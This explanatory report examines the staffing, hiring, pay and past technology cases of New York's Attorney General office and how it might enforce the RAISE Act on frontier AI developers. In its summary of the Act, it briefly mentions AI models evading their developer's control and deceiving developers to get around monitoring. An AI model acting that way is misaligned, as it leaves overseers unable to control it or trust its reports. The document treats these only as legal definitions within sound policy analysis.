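# Technical expertise and staffing of New York's Bureau of Internet and Technology

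## What is the Bureau of Internet and Technology, and why does its expertise matter for AI?

The Bureau of Internet and Technology is the part of the New York Attorney General's office (OAG) that investigates companies over privacy, data security and online deception, and sues them when necessary. The Attorney General (in 2026, Letitia James) is the state's chief legal officer, and her office brings civil cases on behalf of the public. The bureau does not license products, write engineering standards or approve software before release.

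From 1 January 2027, the OAG will also be able to sue the largest AI companies under the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The Act covers the risk that one of the most powerful AI models contributes to mass death or enormous damage. It requires the companies to explain how they test for that risk, do what they have promised, and tell the truth about both. New York has therefore given the enforcement of a law about model testing to an office built for privacy and consumer cases. What can that office judge itself, and where would it have to rely on others?

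### The bureau and its laws

The bureau was formerly called the Internet Bureau. The New York Attorney General's Office briefly described the bureau's work on a 2013 web page, *Internet Bureau*. By then the office had brought cases or reached settlements over issues including child safety, privacy, consumer fraud, spyware, spam, discrimination and free speech. The bureau took tips and complaints directly from the public, mediated disputes between consumers and online sellers, drafted legislation and issued reports on new technology. The office still had the same text online in 2017. The page doesn't list testing technology among the bureau's tasks, but it is only two paragraphs long, so the omission proves little.

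The bureau is now part of the Economic Justice Division, the group of bureaus that deal with business conduct. The New York Attorney General's Office listed it there under its present name in a January 2025 recruitment notice, *Assistant Attorneys General*.

Most of the Bureau's power comes from general statutes. Executive Law section 63(12) lets the Attorney General take any business to court for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and "illegality" includes breaches of other statutes. General Business Law section 349 prohibits deceptive business practices. As Efron explained in *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act Expanding State Enforcement Power*, an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 also lets the Attorney General challenge "unfair" and "abusive" practices, and is the statute's first substantial update in 45 years.

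The SHIELD Act (Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security) requires companies that hold New Yorkers' private information to protect it with reasonable safeguards. In September 2026 the OAG asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, the office cited the SHIELD Act as a legal basis, along with the RAISE Act, its broad civil authority and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

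Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes several newer state laws on particular AI products. Chatbots must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation, and must notify users that they are not talking to a human. Advertisers must disclose AI-generated performers. A ban on unsafe chatbot features for children takes effect in June 2027. These laws concern what a product did to someone or what a company failed to tell them, and an investigator can often see the violation by using the product. None of them requires estimating what a model could do in the hands of a skilled attacker.

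### How an investigation runs

An investigation usually starts with someone outside the office, such as a consumer who complains, a journalist, or a company's employee. Companies also report themselves, because New York law requires them to notify the Attorney General of data breaches that affect residents. Mediation may settle a complaint about one undelivered order.

When complaints form a pattern, or a single event is serious enough, the lawyers open an investigation. They may begin by writing to the company with questions. The stronger tool is a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or sworn testimony. Section 63(12) and section 349 both let the Attorney General issue subpoenas before filing a case, without a judge's approval. The company can ask a court to quash or narrow the subpoena. If the company refuses to comply, the office has to ask a court to compel it.

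Lawyers and analysts then compare the company's public statements with its internal emails, logs, contracts and test results, and they question employees under oath. Technical skill matters even before this stage, because the company has to hand over only what the subpoena covers. A lawyer who does not know that software teams keep records of failed tests will not think to demand them.

After that the office closes the matter, settles or sues. It usually settles through an "assurance of discontinuance", a written agreement in which the company promises to stop the practice, typically pays money and often accepts new controls. If the company later breaks the agreement, the breach is prima facie proof of the underlying violation, which suffices unless the company rebuts it. If talks fail, the office files a civil suit in state court and must show that its version of the facts is more likely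 than not. No judge examines the office's technical reading of the evidence in a case that settles, and a rich company with its own scientists may well prefer that a judge do so.

RAISE Act cases will presumably run the same way, except that the Act's enforcement section provides for a suit and a money penalty but gives the office no power to issue subpoenas or seek injunctions. Another section leaves existing legal remedies intact, so the office could probably use section 63(12) to do both. Section 63(12) requires repeated or persistent illegality, but it counts conduct as "repeated" if it affects more than one person, which should be easy to show for a company with millions of users. The argument looks sound, though no court can have ruled on it before the Act takes effect.

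### The RAISE Act in outline

Hochul signed a first version of the Act in December 2025, after negotiating with lawmakers for a later amendment. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March. The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier article, so commentary from that winter mostly describes rules that will never apply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists changes including a start date of January 2027 and a tenfold cut in the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

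The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

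Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
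- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

One of the law's exclusions covers information that a model outputs if people can already find it publicly "in a substantially similar form". Applying this exclusion to a model's advice on growing a pathogen requires knowing the scientific literature on the subject.

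The Act imposes four main duties. A large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes in detail how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a *transparency report*, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must send the state an *incident report* within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. (California's otherwise similar law allows 15 days.) Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The fourth duty is *registration*, which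 requires a large developer to file a statement of its identity, ownership and contacts and pay a share of the scheme's running costs before it may operate a frontier model in New York.

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances is exempt.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. The Act's penalty section, *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as large, a first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a public finding that the company misled people about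 safety may well hurt it more than the fine. The section does not authorize such suits against smaller frontier developers, although some of the Act's duties apply to them too. The Act also creates no private right of action, so if the Attorney General does not sue a developer that departs from its framework, an injured person cannot sue under the Act instead.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation is

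A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The RAISE Act does not use the phrase, but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into computer networks on its own. Testers build a small, isolated network with some known weaknesses and hide a file on one machine. They give the model a command line, tell it to fetch the file, and run the test 50 times. The model succeeds four times. In its framework, the developer had set the threshold for extra safeguards at 25 successes, so it records a result below the threshold and releases the model with its ordinary protections.

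A lawyer can check much of this, including whether the testers ran the fifty trials promised in the framework, whether the published summary gave the true figure, and whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing the result. These are questions about documents and dates, and the OAG has asked companies such questions for years.

The four successes are harder to judge. The model may be bad at breaking into networks, or the testers may have given it a clumsy prompt, poor tools or too little time, in which case a determined attacker might have got thirty successes out of the same model. Researchers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do *elicitation*. A low score means little without knowing how much of that effort went into the test, and judging this takes somebody who has run such tests.

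How much that gap matters for enforcement is debatable. The Act sets no threshold that a model must meet; the developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and the state holds it to them. On a narrow reading, the OAG only has to compare what the company wrote with what it did, without deciding whether a model is dangerous. That reading works if the framework is specific. But if a framework promises "rigorous" testing or "appropriate" safeguards, nobody can judge whether the company kept its word without a view on what those terms require. The good-faith exception also calls for technical judgment, since whether it was reasonable to call a model safe depends on the quality of the tests behind the statement.

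### Who would do the judging

The work falls to four public bodies.

- The Bureau of Internet and Technology brings the OAG's privacy, data security and online consumer cases.
- The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET Unit, which James announced on 17 November 2026, will lead RAISE Act enforcement from inside the same division and, as FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), work closely with the bureau.
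- The Research and Analytics Department is the OAG's central team of data scientists and analysts, and it supports cases across the office.
- The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, belongs to a different agency, the Department of Financial Services, and administers the Act: it takes in registrations and incident reports, and can write rules.

DIGIT has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers report incidents to DIGIT, so the Attorney General, who has the power to sue, is not the first to hear of them. DIGIT must consider passing reports on to the Attorney General "as appropriate" but does not have to send them.

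The OAG's new unit formally holds the technical role within the office. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists technical expertise for investigations across the office among the unit's tasks, along with enforcement and policy proposals. But according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), the recruits the office sought later that month were attorneys.

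## How many people work on technology cases, and what are they trained in?

The Bureau of Internet and Technology probably has between a dozen and forty people. Lawyers lead its cases, and the OAG does not require them to have technical training. Most of the office's programmers and statisticians seem to work in a central department, which had ten staff in 2023 and also serves the other bureaus. The ASSET Unit had a head but no announced team when James introduced it in November 2026.

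Much of the evidence about skills comes from job notices. A notice lists the skills the office considered essential, but the person hired may know far more. For example, a bureau lawyer may have a computer science degree that is not mentioned in the notice.

### How large the bureau is

The OAG's recruitment notices for the bureau describe its work and its posts but not its size. Four kinds of public record can help, each with a gap:

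- Budget documents and testimony to the legislature usually count staff for the whole office or for a broad program. A figure for the Economic Justice Division would set a ceiling for the bureau, which is only one part of it.
- State payroll data list employees by agency and job title. A privacy litigator and a lawyer who defends the state in a prison lawsuit are both assistant attorneys general, so the title does not reveal the bureau.
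- The signature block of a complaint names the lawyers on one lawsuit. It leaves out analysts, and also lawyers whose investigations settle before anyone files.
- Announcements of cases often credit analysts and data scientists along with the lawyers. A year of these credits would probably give the best list of names, though it would miss people whose investigations were still confidential and might include some who had since left.

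The job notices allow a rough estimate of nine people. *Paid Internship w/Bureau of Internet & Technology*, a 2026 notice for students from the Office of the New York State Attorney General, mentions the bureau's detectives, mediators and support staff. The estimate counts two people in each of those groups, plus a chief, a deputy chief and one research analyst.

The lawyers are harder to count. A stable team's size is about the number of people it hires each year multiplied by the number of years they stay. Between November 2023 and July 2025, the OAG issued four notices for bureau lawyers, which can be treated as two years of hiring. The first two notices were for one post each, and the last two were for an unstated number of "attorneys".

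The low estimate is 12 people, including three lawyers. This assumes that the last three notices were all attempts to fill the same two vacancies, so that the bureau had three openings in two years, or 1.5 a year, and that each lawyer stayed only the two years the office requires. The high estimate is 39 people, including 30 lawyers. This assumes that "attorneys" meant four each time and that no vacancy was advertised twice, which makes ten openings, or five a year, and that lawyers stay for six years.

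Neither end of the range is very likely. Three lawyers could hardly have sued TikTok while handling data breaches and drafting legislation. The high figure assumes that the bureau's size is stable. A growing bureau would hire faster for its size, so the same number of openings would suggest a smaller team. Even forty people would be about 2% of the OAG, which employed over 2,000 people in late 2025, according to *Data Scientist*, a notice from the Office of the New York State Attorney General for an investigations post.

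### What the bureau requires of its lawyers

The Office of the New York State Attorney General (OAG) listed much the same requirements in *Assistant Attorney General for the Bureau of Internet and Technology in NYC* (2023) and its 2024 notice of the same title. Applicants needed at least five years of litigation experience, strong writing, a commitment to public service and "an interest in technology and related legal issues". The OAG preferred, but did not require, knowledge of technology, privacy or data security, or experience working with them. At the start of both notices, the OAG says it is seeking someone with experience in "information technology and consumer protection law", but the list of requirements does not include that experience.

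The New York Attorney General's Office advertised again on 14 July 2025, this time for several lawyers. It kept the five-year rule and still preferred technical knowledge without requiring it. The pay was $83,594 to $178,463, plus $4,000 in location pay. The range had barely changed since the previous winter, when the OAG's *Assistant Attorney General* listing gave $84,559 to $176,665. In April 2026 the office was offering the July 2025 range to antitrust lawyers in the same division.

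A new lawyer must commit to staying for two years, but an investigation of a large technology company can easily last longer if it ends in a lawsuit. A lawyer who has spent months learning how the company's systems work may therefore leave before anyone testifies about them.

Bureau lawyers must also live in New York or plan to move there, be admitted to practice in the state, and be United States citizens. The citizenship rule comes from the state's Public Officers Law and, according to the notices, applies to the office's attorneys. The OAG's notices for analysts and data scientists don't mention it, which matters for AI work because many people who know how to test models are not U.S. citizens.

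The examples of the bureau's work changed more than the requirements did. In 2023 and 2024 the OAG told applicants about broadband speeds, data breaches, false endorsements and speculative tickets, which resellers offer before owning them. By July 2025 it listed harm to young people from social media first. None of the three notices mentions artificial intelligence, although the last went out while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the first version of the RAISE Act.

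The office set a somewhat higher technical standard for the bureau's chief. In its 2018 job posting, *Bureau Chief*, the Office of the New York State Attorney General sought an experienced litigator with at least ten years in the field, supervisory and policy experience, and "technological acumen". The chief would also deal regularly with academics and the technology industry. Those contacts could be as useful as personal expertise, since they could help the chief quickly find out whether a company's explanation makes sense.

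Attorney General Barbara Underwood appointed Kim Berger bureau chief in June 2018. According to *A.G. Underwood Announces Appointment Of Kim Berger As New Internet And Technology Bureau Chief* (2018), Berger had nearly three decades of experience, including prosecuting computer and intellectual property crimes. She had been a federal prosecutor in New York and California and a deputy chief in the Justice Department's fraud section. She had also worked as a lawyer for Tesla and, in France, for Microsoft, where she was lead attorney on a digital investigations team. The appointment suggests that the office wanted a leader who had built large cases and worked as a lawyer inside technology companies, but it is eight years old and is weaker evidence of who runs the bureau in 2026.

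### The bureau's own analyst

In late 2025 the OAG advertised a non-lawyer position in the bureau, for a research analyst, at a salary of $68,315 plus $4,000 in location pay (Office of the New York State Attorney General, *Research Analyst*, 2025). The analyst would report to the chief and deputy chief and work on a range of cases, with a particular focus on violent extremism on social media.

The job combines investigation, policy research and data work. The analyst would gather facts online, assess tips about violence planned or promoted on social media, follow new regulations, and review public comments on rules that protect children online. The analyst would also draft subpoenas and read the documents that companies send back. For larger matters, the analyst would build datasets from websites, PDFs and APIs (interfaces that let one program request data from another) and use the Research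 and Analytics Department's tools.

That could be very useful in a RAISE Act case. An analyst who reads every version of a company's safety framework and compares the changes with the company's release dates may find a violation without running any tests.

But the post didn't require the skills of an AI researcher. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree, familiarity with technology policy, and proficiency with research databases, Excel and Access. Software engineering experience, data security training, and an understanding of the law and policy of AI regulation were "pluses". The OAG included AI among the bureau's recent investigations and counted an interest in AI as one of several relevant backgrounds, alongside cryptocurrency and online fraud.

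Applications were first due on 5 December 2025. A second listing of the same post, the OAG's *Research Analyst*, extended the deadline to 19 December. The office may have struggled to find the right person at that salary, or it may have wanted a larger pool over the holidays.

The detectives and mediators spend at least part of their time on consumer complaints. The student recruit for 2026 was to help them with intake, information requests and general inquiries from the public, and to update the bureau's database. Complaints are a good way to find a deceptive online shop or a chatbot that misled its users, but not a developer that skipped a weapons test, because its customers have no way of knowing.

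### The Research and Analytics Department

The OAG's staff with stronger technical skills work outside the bureau, in the Research and Analytics Department (RAD). RAD is part of the Executive Division, and its director reports to the Attorney General's chief of staff. In August 2023, the OAG's job posting for a new director, *Director of Research & Analytics*, described RAD as a team of ten data scientists, analysts and technologists. The whole office then had over 1,800 employees.

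The OAG advertised at least three data science posts in 2024 and 2025, so RAD may have grown since then, though some of those posts may have been to replace people who left. RAD also does a lot of work besides technology cases. It has worked on opioids, e-cigarettes, auto lending and the police response to protests, and it helps direct grant programs worth millions of dollars. A long AI investigation would need time from the same few people who do this other work.

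The late 2025 notice for a data scientist describes how the team works on a case. The data scientist first discusses with the lawyers what they suspect and what data could confirm or refute it. The data scientist then helps the lawyers demand the data, checks whether it is reliable, analyzes it and works out how uncertain the results are. The job may also involve writing an expert report for the court and defending it in a deposition, in which the other side's lawyers question the witness under oath.

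Suppose a developer says it ran every test in its framework. A lawyer might request "all documents concerning testing" and get ten thousand pages of PDFs. A data scientist, even one with no knowledge of biology or hacking, would tell the lawyer to demand the raw log files, with a timestamp and model version for each run. The data scientist could then count the runs, look for gaps and check whether the developer had tested the model it released or an earlier one.

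The OAG wanted applicants with an advanced degree in a field such as economics, computer science, statistics or engineering, or a bachelor's degree with equivalent experience. Applicants also needed at least two years of research experience, had to know programming and databases, and had to submit a code sample instead of a writing sample. The salary was $111,228 plus $4,000.

In 2024 the office advertised for a data scientist to work mainly on voting rights. New York had recently passed a Voting Rights Act with a "preclearance" program, which requires local governments to get approval before they change certain election rules. Applicants had to be able to make maps, run geographic analyses and work with electoral data.

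The other specialty was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. In May 2025, the Office of the New York State Attorney General's *Data Scientist* (2025) advertised a post that reported both to RAD's director and to the managers of the Investor Protection Bureau, which polices securities fraud. It required much deeper subject knowledge than the general post. Applicants had to understand blockchains (the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions) and be able to analyze smart contracts (programs that move such assets automatically). The recruit would trace transactions, train colleagues and testify at trial if necessary.

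The cryptocurrency specialist's post is probably the best precedent for AI. When a new technology produced cases that generalists could not handle, the OAG created a post for someone who knew the technology and placed that person close to the lawyers. It could do the same with a specialist in testing AI models, who might report to both RAD and the ASSET Unit. The cryptocurrency specialist's job included working with outside expert witnesses on complex investigations, so the office did not expect one person to know everything.

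### Whether any post calls for AI expertise

One recent post does require knowledge of machine learning, the methods by which software learns patterns from data. In July 2026 the Office of the New York State Attorney General advertised for someone to head a newly created section (*Director, Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, NYS AG (6454)*, 2026). Applicants needed expertise in machine learning algorithms, up-to-date familiarity with large language models, and at least seven years of experience with data systems and analytics.

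That job is in the Information Technology Bureau near Albany and is meant to help the OAG use AI in its own work. The director would recommend tools for legal research and case management, organize the office's data and records, and keep sensitive files secure. The director may well be able to explain to an enforcement lawyer how a language model works, but choosing a safe tool for summarizing case files is very different from judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The listed duties do not include investigations of AI companies.

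Machine learning was preferred but not required for the two RAD posts with the broadest remit. The table lists the main advertised posts, and the pay shown includes any location supplement.

| Post | Advertised | Machine learning skills | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau lawyer | July 2025 | Not mentioned | $87,594–$182,463 |
| Bureau research analyst | Late 2025 | Not mentioned | $72,315 |
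| RAD director | August 2023 | Not mentioned | $154,927 |
| RAD data scientist, voting rights | 2024 | Preferred | $111,388 |
| RAD data scientist, digital assets | May 2025 | Not mentioned | $111,988 |
| RAD data scientist, investigations | Late 2025 | Preferred | $115,228 |
| Director of enterprise AI (internal IT) | July 2026 | Required | $142,032–$149,287 |

The OAG did not ask in any of these notices for a security researcher, a biologist or anyone who had tested an AI model for dangerous capabilities. It came closest in the notice for the RAD director, where it preferred someone with a conceptual grasp of online trackers, data security and "attack vectors", the routes an intruder can use to get into a system. A person can understand those routes well enough to question a company about a data breach without being able to break into a system.

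Someone might meet the OAG's preference for machine learning experience without ever having tested a language model. The methods that the OAG listed for its data scientists include neural networks, which are the basis of modern language models, but also random forests and generalized linear models, which analysts use for prediction and classification. A data scientist might have used all of them only to find suspicious transactions.

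The earlier example of a model that fetched a file from a protected network in four of fifty attempts shows the difference. A RAD data scientist could calculate that, if the attempts were independent, the model's true success rate in that setup was probably between 3% and 19%. The developer's threshold was 50%, so bad luck is not a plausible reason for the low score. But the calculation cannot show whether better elicitation would have raised the rate above the threshold, and a data scientist who had never run such tests would have little basis for an opinion.

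The OAG did not require knowledge of AI testing in these notices, but some people in its office of 2,000 may still have it. The notices are a sample of three years' hiring, and many of the staff joined under earlier ones.

### The ASSET Unit's leader and recruits

James announced the ASSET Unit 45 days before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. Legal 500 described it as apparently the first state enforcement team in the country organized solely around AI. Besides the RAISE Act, the unit has to deal with chatbot safety, digital scams, data privacy and cybersecurity. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* mentions fake celebrity endorsements of investments as an existing concern of the office. Many of the unit's subjects overlap with the bureau's. The November accounts do not explain how the two will divide cases that fall under both.

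The unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the Economic Justice Division, where she helped draft the rules for two New York laws, the SAFE for Kids Act and the Child Data Protection Act. Her Family Online Safety Institute biography, *Cristy Phillips*, describes them as protections against addictive algorithms and exploitative data collection.

According to Fordham University's biography *Cristy Phillips*, earlier in her career she handled civil cases for the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan for nine years and rose to deputy chief of its civil frauds unit. She next worked as deputy general counsel of a financial technology incubator, then as general counsel and chief compliance officer of Check Technologies, which sells payroll software. She has a law degree from New York University.

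That background suits much of the Act. Lawyers in a civil fraud case have to show that a statement was false and often that the company knew it, and the OAG would do much the same with a misleading claim about catastrophic risk. A former compliance officer also knows how a company turns a written policy into daily practice, and where that tends to go wrong. Neither biography mentions scientific training or experience testing AI models, so Phillips would presumably need advice from someone else on those subjects.

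It was not yet clear in November who that would be. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that hiring was under way. Legal 500 mentioned only attorneys, and none of the November accounts mentioned a target size, a budget, or a search for engineers or scientists.

That is weak evidence of who the unit will eventually employ. A law firm that writes for companies has little reason to list every vacancy, and an office may sensibly hire lawyers first and technologists once it knows what cases it has. Still, the unit cannot fill its technical role with attorneys alone unless they have technical skills that few attorneys have.

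Borrowing people from RAD would be quickest, and would work for questions about logs and statistics. A joint post on the cryptocurrency model would take longer but would bring in new knowledge. The Economic Justice Division has also looked for a senior expert who need not be a lawyer. An older OAG notice, *New Job Opportunity for Chief Economist*, describes the job as guiding the office's top decision makers in evaluating economic evidence during investigations, lawsuits and settlements. A chief scientist for AI could help them evaluate safety tests in the same way, and would be especially valuable in cases that settle before a judge sees the evidence.

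### Whether the pay would attract an evaluator

The OAG's pay scales favor lawyers over technologists. A bureau lawyer can earn up to $182,463, 58% more than the advertised pay for an investigations data scientist. The lawyer's post has a wide salary range, while the data scientist's has a single hiring rate. If the OAG applies that rate strictly, someone with ten years of experience testing AI models would start on the same salary as someone with two years of general research experience.

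The largest AI companies can offer far more. For example, if a developer paid an experienced evaluator a hypothetical $300,000 a year, moving to the data scientist post would mean a pay cut of about $185,000, or 62%. The RAD director's salary, as advertised in 2023, would be about half of what the evaluator had earned. The gap would be narrower for someone from a university or nonprofit, where the OAG could more realistically recruit.

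Other parts of state government have the same difficulty. StateScoop cited a November 2026 report from an association of chief information officers in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The report was about how states manage their own AI programs, so it doesn't measure enforcement capacity. But those programs would compete with the OAG for some of the same people.

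The OAG has some freedom in how it hires. It placed the cryptocurrency post in the civil service's "exempt class", so applicants do not have to sit a competitive examination. It also lets staff work from home up to two days a week. Neither would make up for a 62% pay cut, but one or two experienced evaluators would be enough to change what the office could do, and a few people may accept much lower pay to work for the public.

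## What technical work has the bureau done, and who did it?

The OAG's finished investigations are better evidence of what its staff can do than its job notices, which show what skills it looks for. Since 2021, the OAG has traced millions of fake public comments, monitored forums where criminals trade passwords, tested privacy controls on popular websites, and used companies' records to show why hackers got in. It has not tested an AI model for dangerous capabilities or audited a developer's tests in any public case.

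It is less clear who did the work. All of it falls within the bureau's field, but most published accounts credit the OAG as a whole or James herself, so it is partly guesswork how the bureau's lawyers and analysts divided the work with RAD's data scientists.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies extra for faster delivery (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the OAG wanted to know how many were genuine and who had sent the rest.

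In May 2021 it announced that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, in a statement that the blog 100percentbronx (2021) reprinted. The largest broadband companies had secretly funded a campaign to repeal net neutrality, and marketing firms working on the campaign had submitted more than 8.5 million comments in the names of real people. Another 9.3 million comments, in favor of net neutrality, used made-up names. A 19-year-old college student had sent most of those with automated software.

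The marketing firms were "lead generators", which collect consumers' details, in this case by offering gift cards and sweepstakes entries. The broadband industry hired them to sign up real supporters, but nearly all the firms invented responses and submitted them in real people's names. A data scientist can help prove this by finding millions of comments that share wording, timing or a pattern of names, which suggests a common origin. But the pattern can't show who paid for the comments or whether the people named had agreed. For that, the lawyers would have needed contracts, emails and the firms' sign-up records.

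The office had not found the source of 1.6 million pro-net neutrality comments filed under fake names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

Three lead generators settled in 2021 for more than $4.4 million. The largest, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments. Three more companies settled in 2023, and the New York amounts listed in Insurance Journal (2023) total $493,750. The 2023 settlements came six years after the comments arrived, while new bureau lawyers have to commit to staying for only two years.

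In the reprinted announcement, the OAG thanked the attorneys general of Colorado, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia, and the San Diego district attorney, but named none of its own staff. RAD very probably did much of the counting, since the bureau's research analyst needs to know Excel and Access, and 22 million comments would fill about twenty Excel sheets.

### Stolen passwords

"Credential stuffing" exploits people who reuse passwords. An attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from one website and uses a program to try them on others. The law firm Hunton explained that most attempts fail, but that attackers make a great many.

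To find companies whose customers had lost accounts this way, OAG staff spent several months monitoring online communities that deal in compromised accounts and, according to CPO Magazine, reviewed thousands of posts containing stolen logins. In January 2022 the office announced that it had found more than 1.1 million compromised accounts at 17 well-known retailers, restaurant chains and delivery services. It alerted all 17 companies, which investigated and took steps to protect their customers. The office also published a guide to preventing the attacks.

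The work took patience and knowledge of where criminals trade, but nobody at the OAG had to break into anything. The bureau's detectives or an analyst could have done most of it. The total covers only accounts found in the places the staff watched, so the real number may have been much higher. The companies, not the state, then examined their own systems.

The guide had some lasting value. Hackers later used stolen credentials against 23andMe, a genetic testing company, and exposed the data of 6.9 million people. *Attorney General James Secures $18 Million From 23andMe*, the New York Attorney General's announcement of the resulting settlement, states that the company had not required a second proof of identity at login, checked passwords against lists of known stolen ones, or looked into a huge spike in login attempts. An office that had already studied credential stuffing would have known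 to ask about all of these.

### Privacy controls that did nothing

Many websites have a pop-up that lets visitors turn off tracking. In 2024 the OAG tested these controls and reported in its guide for businesses that they were "effectively broken" on more than a dozen popular sites, which together had tens of millions of visitors a month (New York Attorney General, 2024). The sites still tracked visitors who had tried to turn tracking off.

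In a basic version of the test, the tester opens a site in a clean browser, records which other companies' computers the browser contacts, switches off tracking, loads the page again and compares the two lists. If an advertising company is still on the second list and still receives data that identifies the visitor, the tracking control has probably failed.

The OAG also worked out why the controls failed. Websites use "tags", small pieces of code that send data to advertisers and analytics companies. A consent tool blocks the categories of tags that a visitor rejects. According to Hunton's *NY AG Publishes Privacy Guides on Website Tracking*, the most common fault was that nobody had assigned a tag to a category, so the tool did not block it. Other businesses had written tags directly into their pages, where the tool could not control them. Some had turned on a tag's privacy setting only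 for states with comprehensive privacy laws, and New York has no such law.

This is the closest the office has publicly come to testing a model. Its staff compared a company's claim about a product with what the product did, then found why the two differed. An investigator could use the same engineering skills to disprove a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, since one recorded counterexample would be enough.

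Anyone with a browser can repeat the tracker test, but showing that an AI model can't do something takes skill at drawing out what it can do. The website work isn't evidence that anyone at the OAG has that skill or would know when they had tried enough.

### Where the facts come from in a data breach

In data breach cases, most of the evidence belongs to the company that lost the data. For example, on 16 October 2026 James and Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, announced a settlement with Boston Children's Health Physicians (BCHP), a network of children's doctors, and XTIUM, which provided BCHP's network security. Hackers had entered XTIUM's systems in August 2024 and reached the networks of 18 clients. According to *Pediatric health network, vendor to pay New York $2.1 million* (2026), the hackers stole the records of about 825,000 New Yorkers from BCHP.

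Much of the states' case against BCHP was about what its managers knew. Ledda reported in *NY and CT get $2.7M settlement from health network BCHP* (2026) that a 2023 audit had found that BCHP had no incident response plan, lacked common security policies and had no program for assessing its security vendor. Data security executives had also known for at least two years that an archive of more than a million billing records was unencrypted. Lawyers can prove what managers knew with an audit report, emails and testimony, without reconstructing the attack.

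Neither the investigators nor XTIUM could fully reconstruct the attack, because they could not determine how the hackers had entered XTIUM's system. According to Ledda, XTIUM lacked oversight procedures that would have detected misuse. If a company doesn't record what happens on its network, even a very skilled investigator who arrives months later has little to examine. The states could still settle because their complaint was about poor safeguards, including the lack of monitoring. An AI developer that kept no logs of its safety tests would leave the OAG with a similar gap in the evidence.

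The health technology company PJ&A, by contrast, had evidence of its breach but did not look at it. Hackers logged in with an employee's credentials in March 2023 and eventually reached the files of 13.3 million patients. Cybernews reported in *Healthcare company faces $10M penalty over failure to protect patient data* that PJ&A's security software recorded the intruders, but that the company had not set it up to alert anyone. PJ&A learned of the breach two months later, when the hackers contacted the company. An investigator could establish most of this from the company's own logs and settings.

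Specialists hired by the breached company often do the hardest forensic work. Albany ENT & Allergy Services, a medical practice, suffered two ransomware attacks ten days apart in 2023. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $2.25 Million from Capital Region Health Care Provider*, the practice hired a different cybersecurity firm after the second attack, and that firm found the flaw that had let the hackers in. At HealthAlliance, another health care provider, a forensic investigation confirmed what the hackers had stolen, but Legal Newsline did not report who conducted the investigation.

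But the OAG found that Albany ENT had failed to tell the state about more than 80,000 exposed driver's license numbers, and that the practice's storage devices still held unprotected private information months after the attacks. These findings are probably the best evidence that the office's staff can read a company's technical records critically, because the company had missed or left out both problems.

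Albany ENT, however, employed nobody with information security expertise. It had outsourced that work to two vendors, which it failed to supervise. The OAG's staff may well have understood the practice's systems better than its managers did. But in a case about a frontier model, the developer's staff would include the people who designed the tests, and they would know far more about those tests than the OAG's staff.

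### Who checks that a company keeps its promises

The bureau has at most a few dozen people, so it can't inspect every company that promises to improve its security. Instead, its settlements rely on reviews by outside firms and by the company itself, and on the threat of further penalties.

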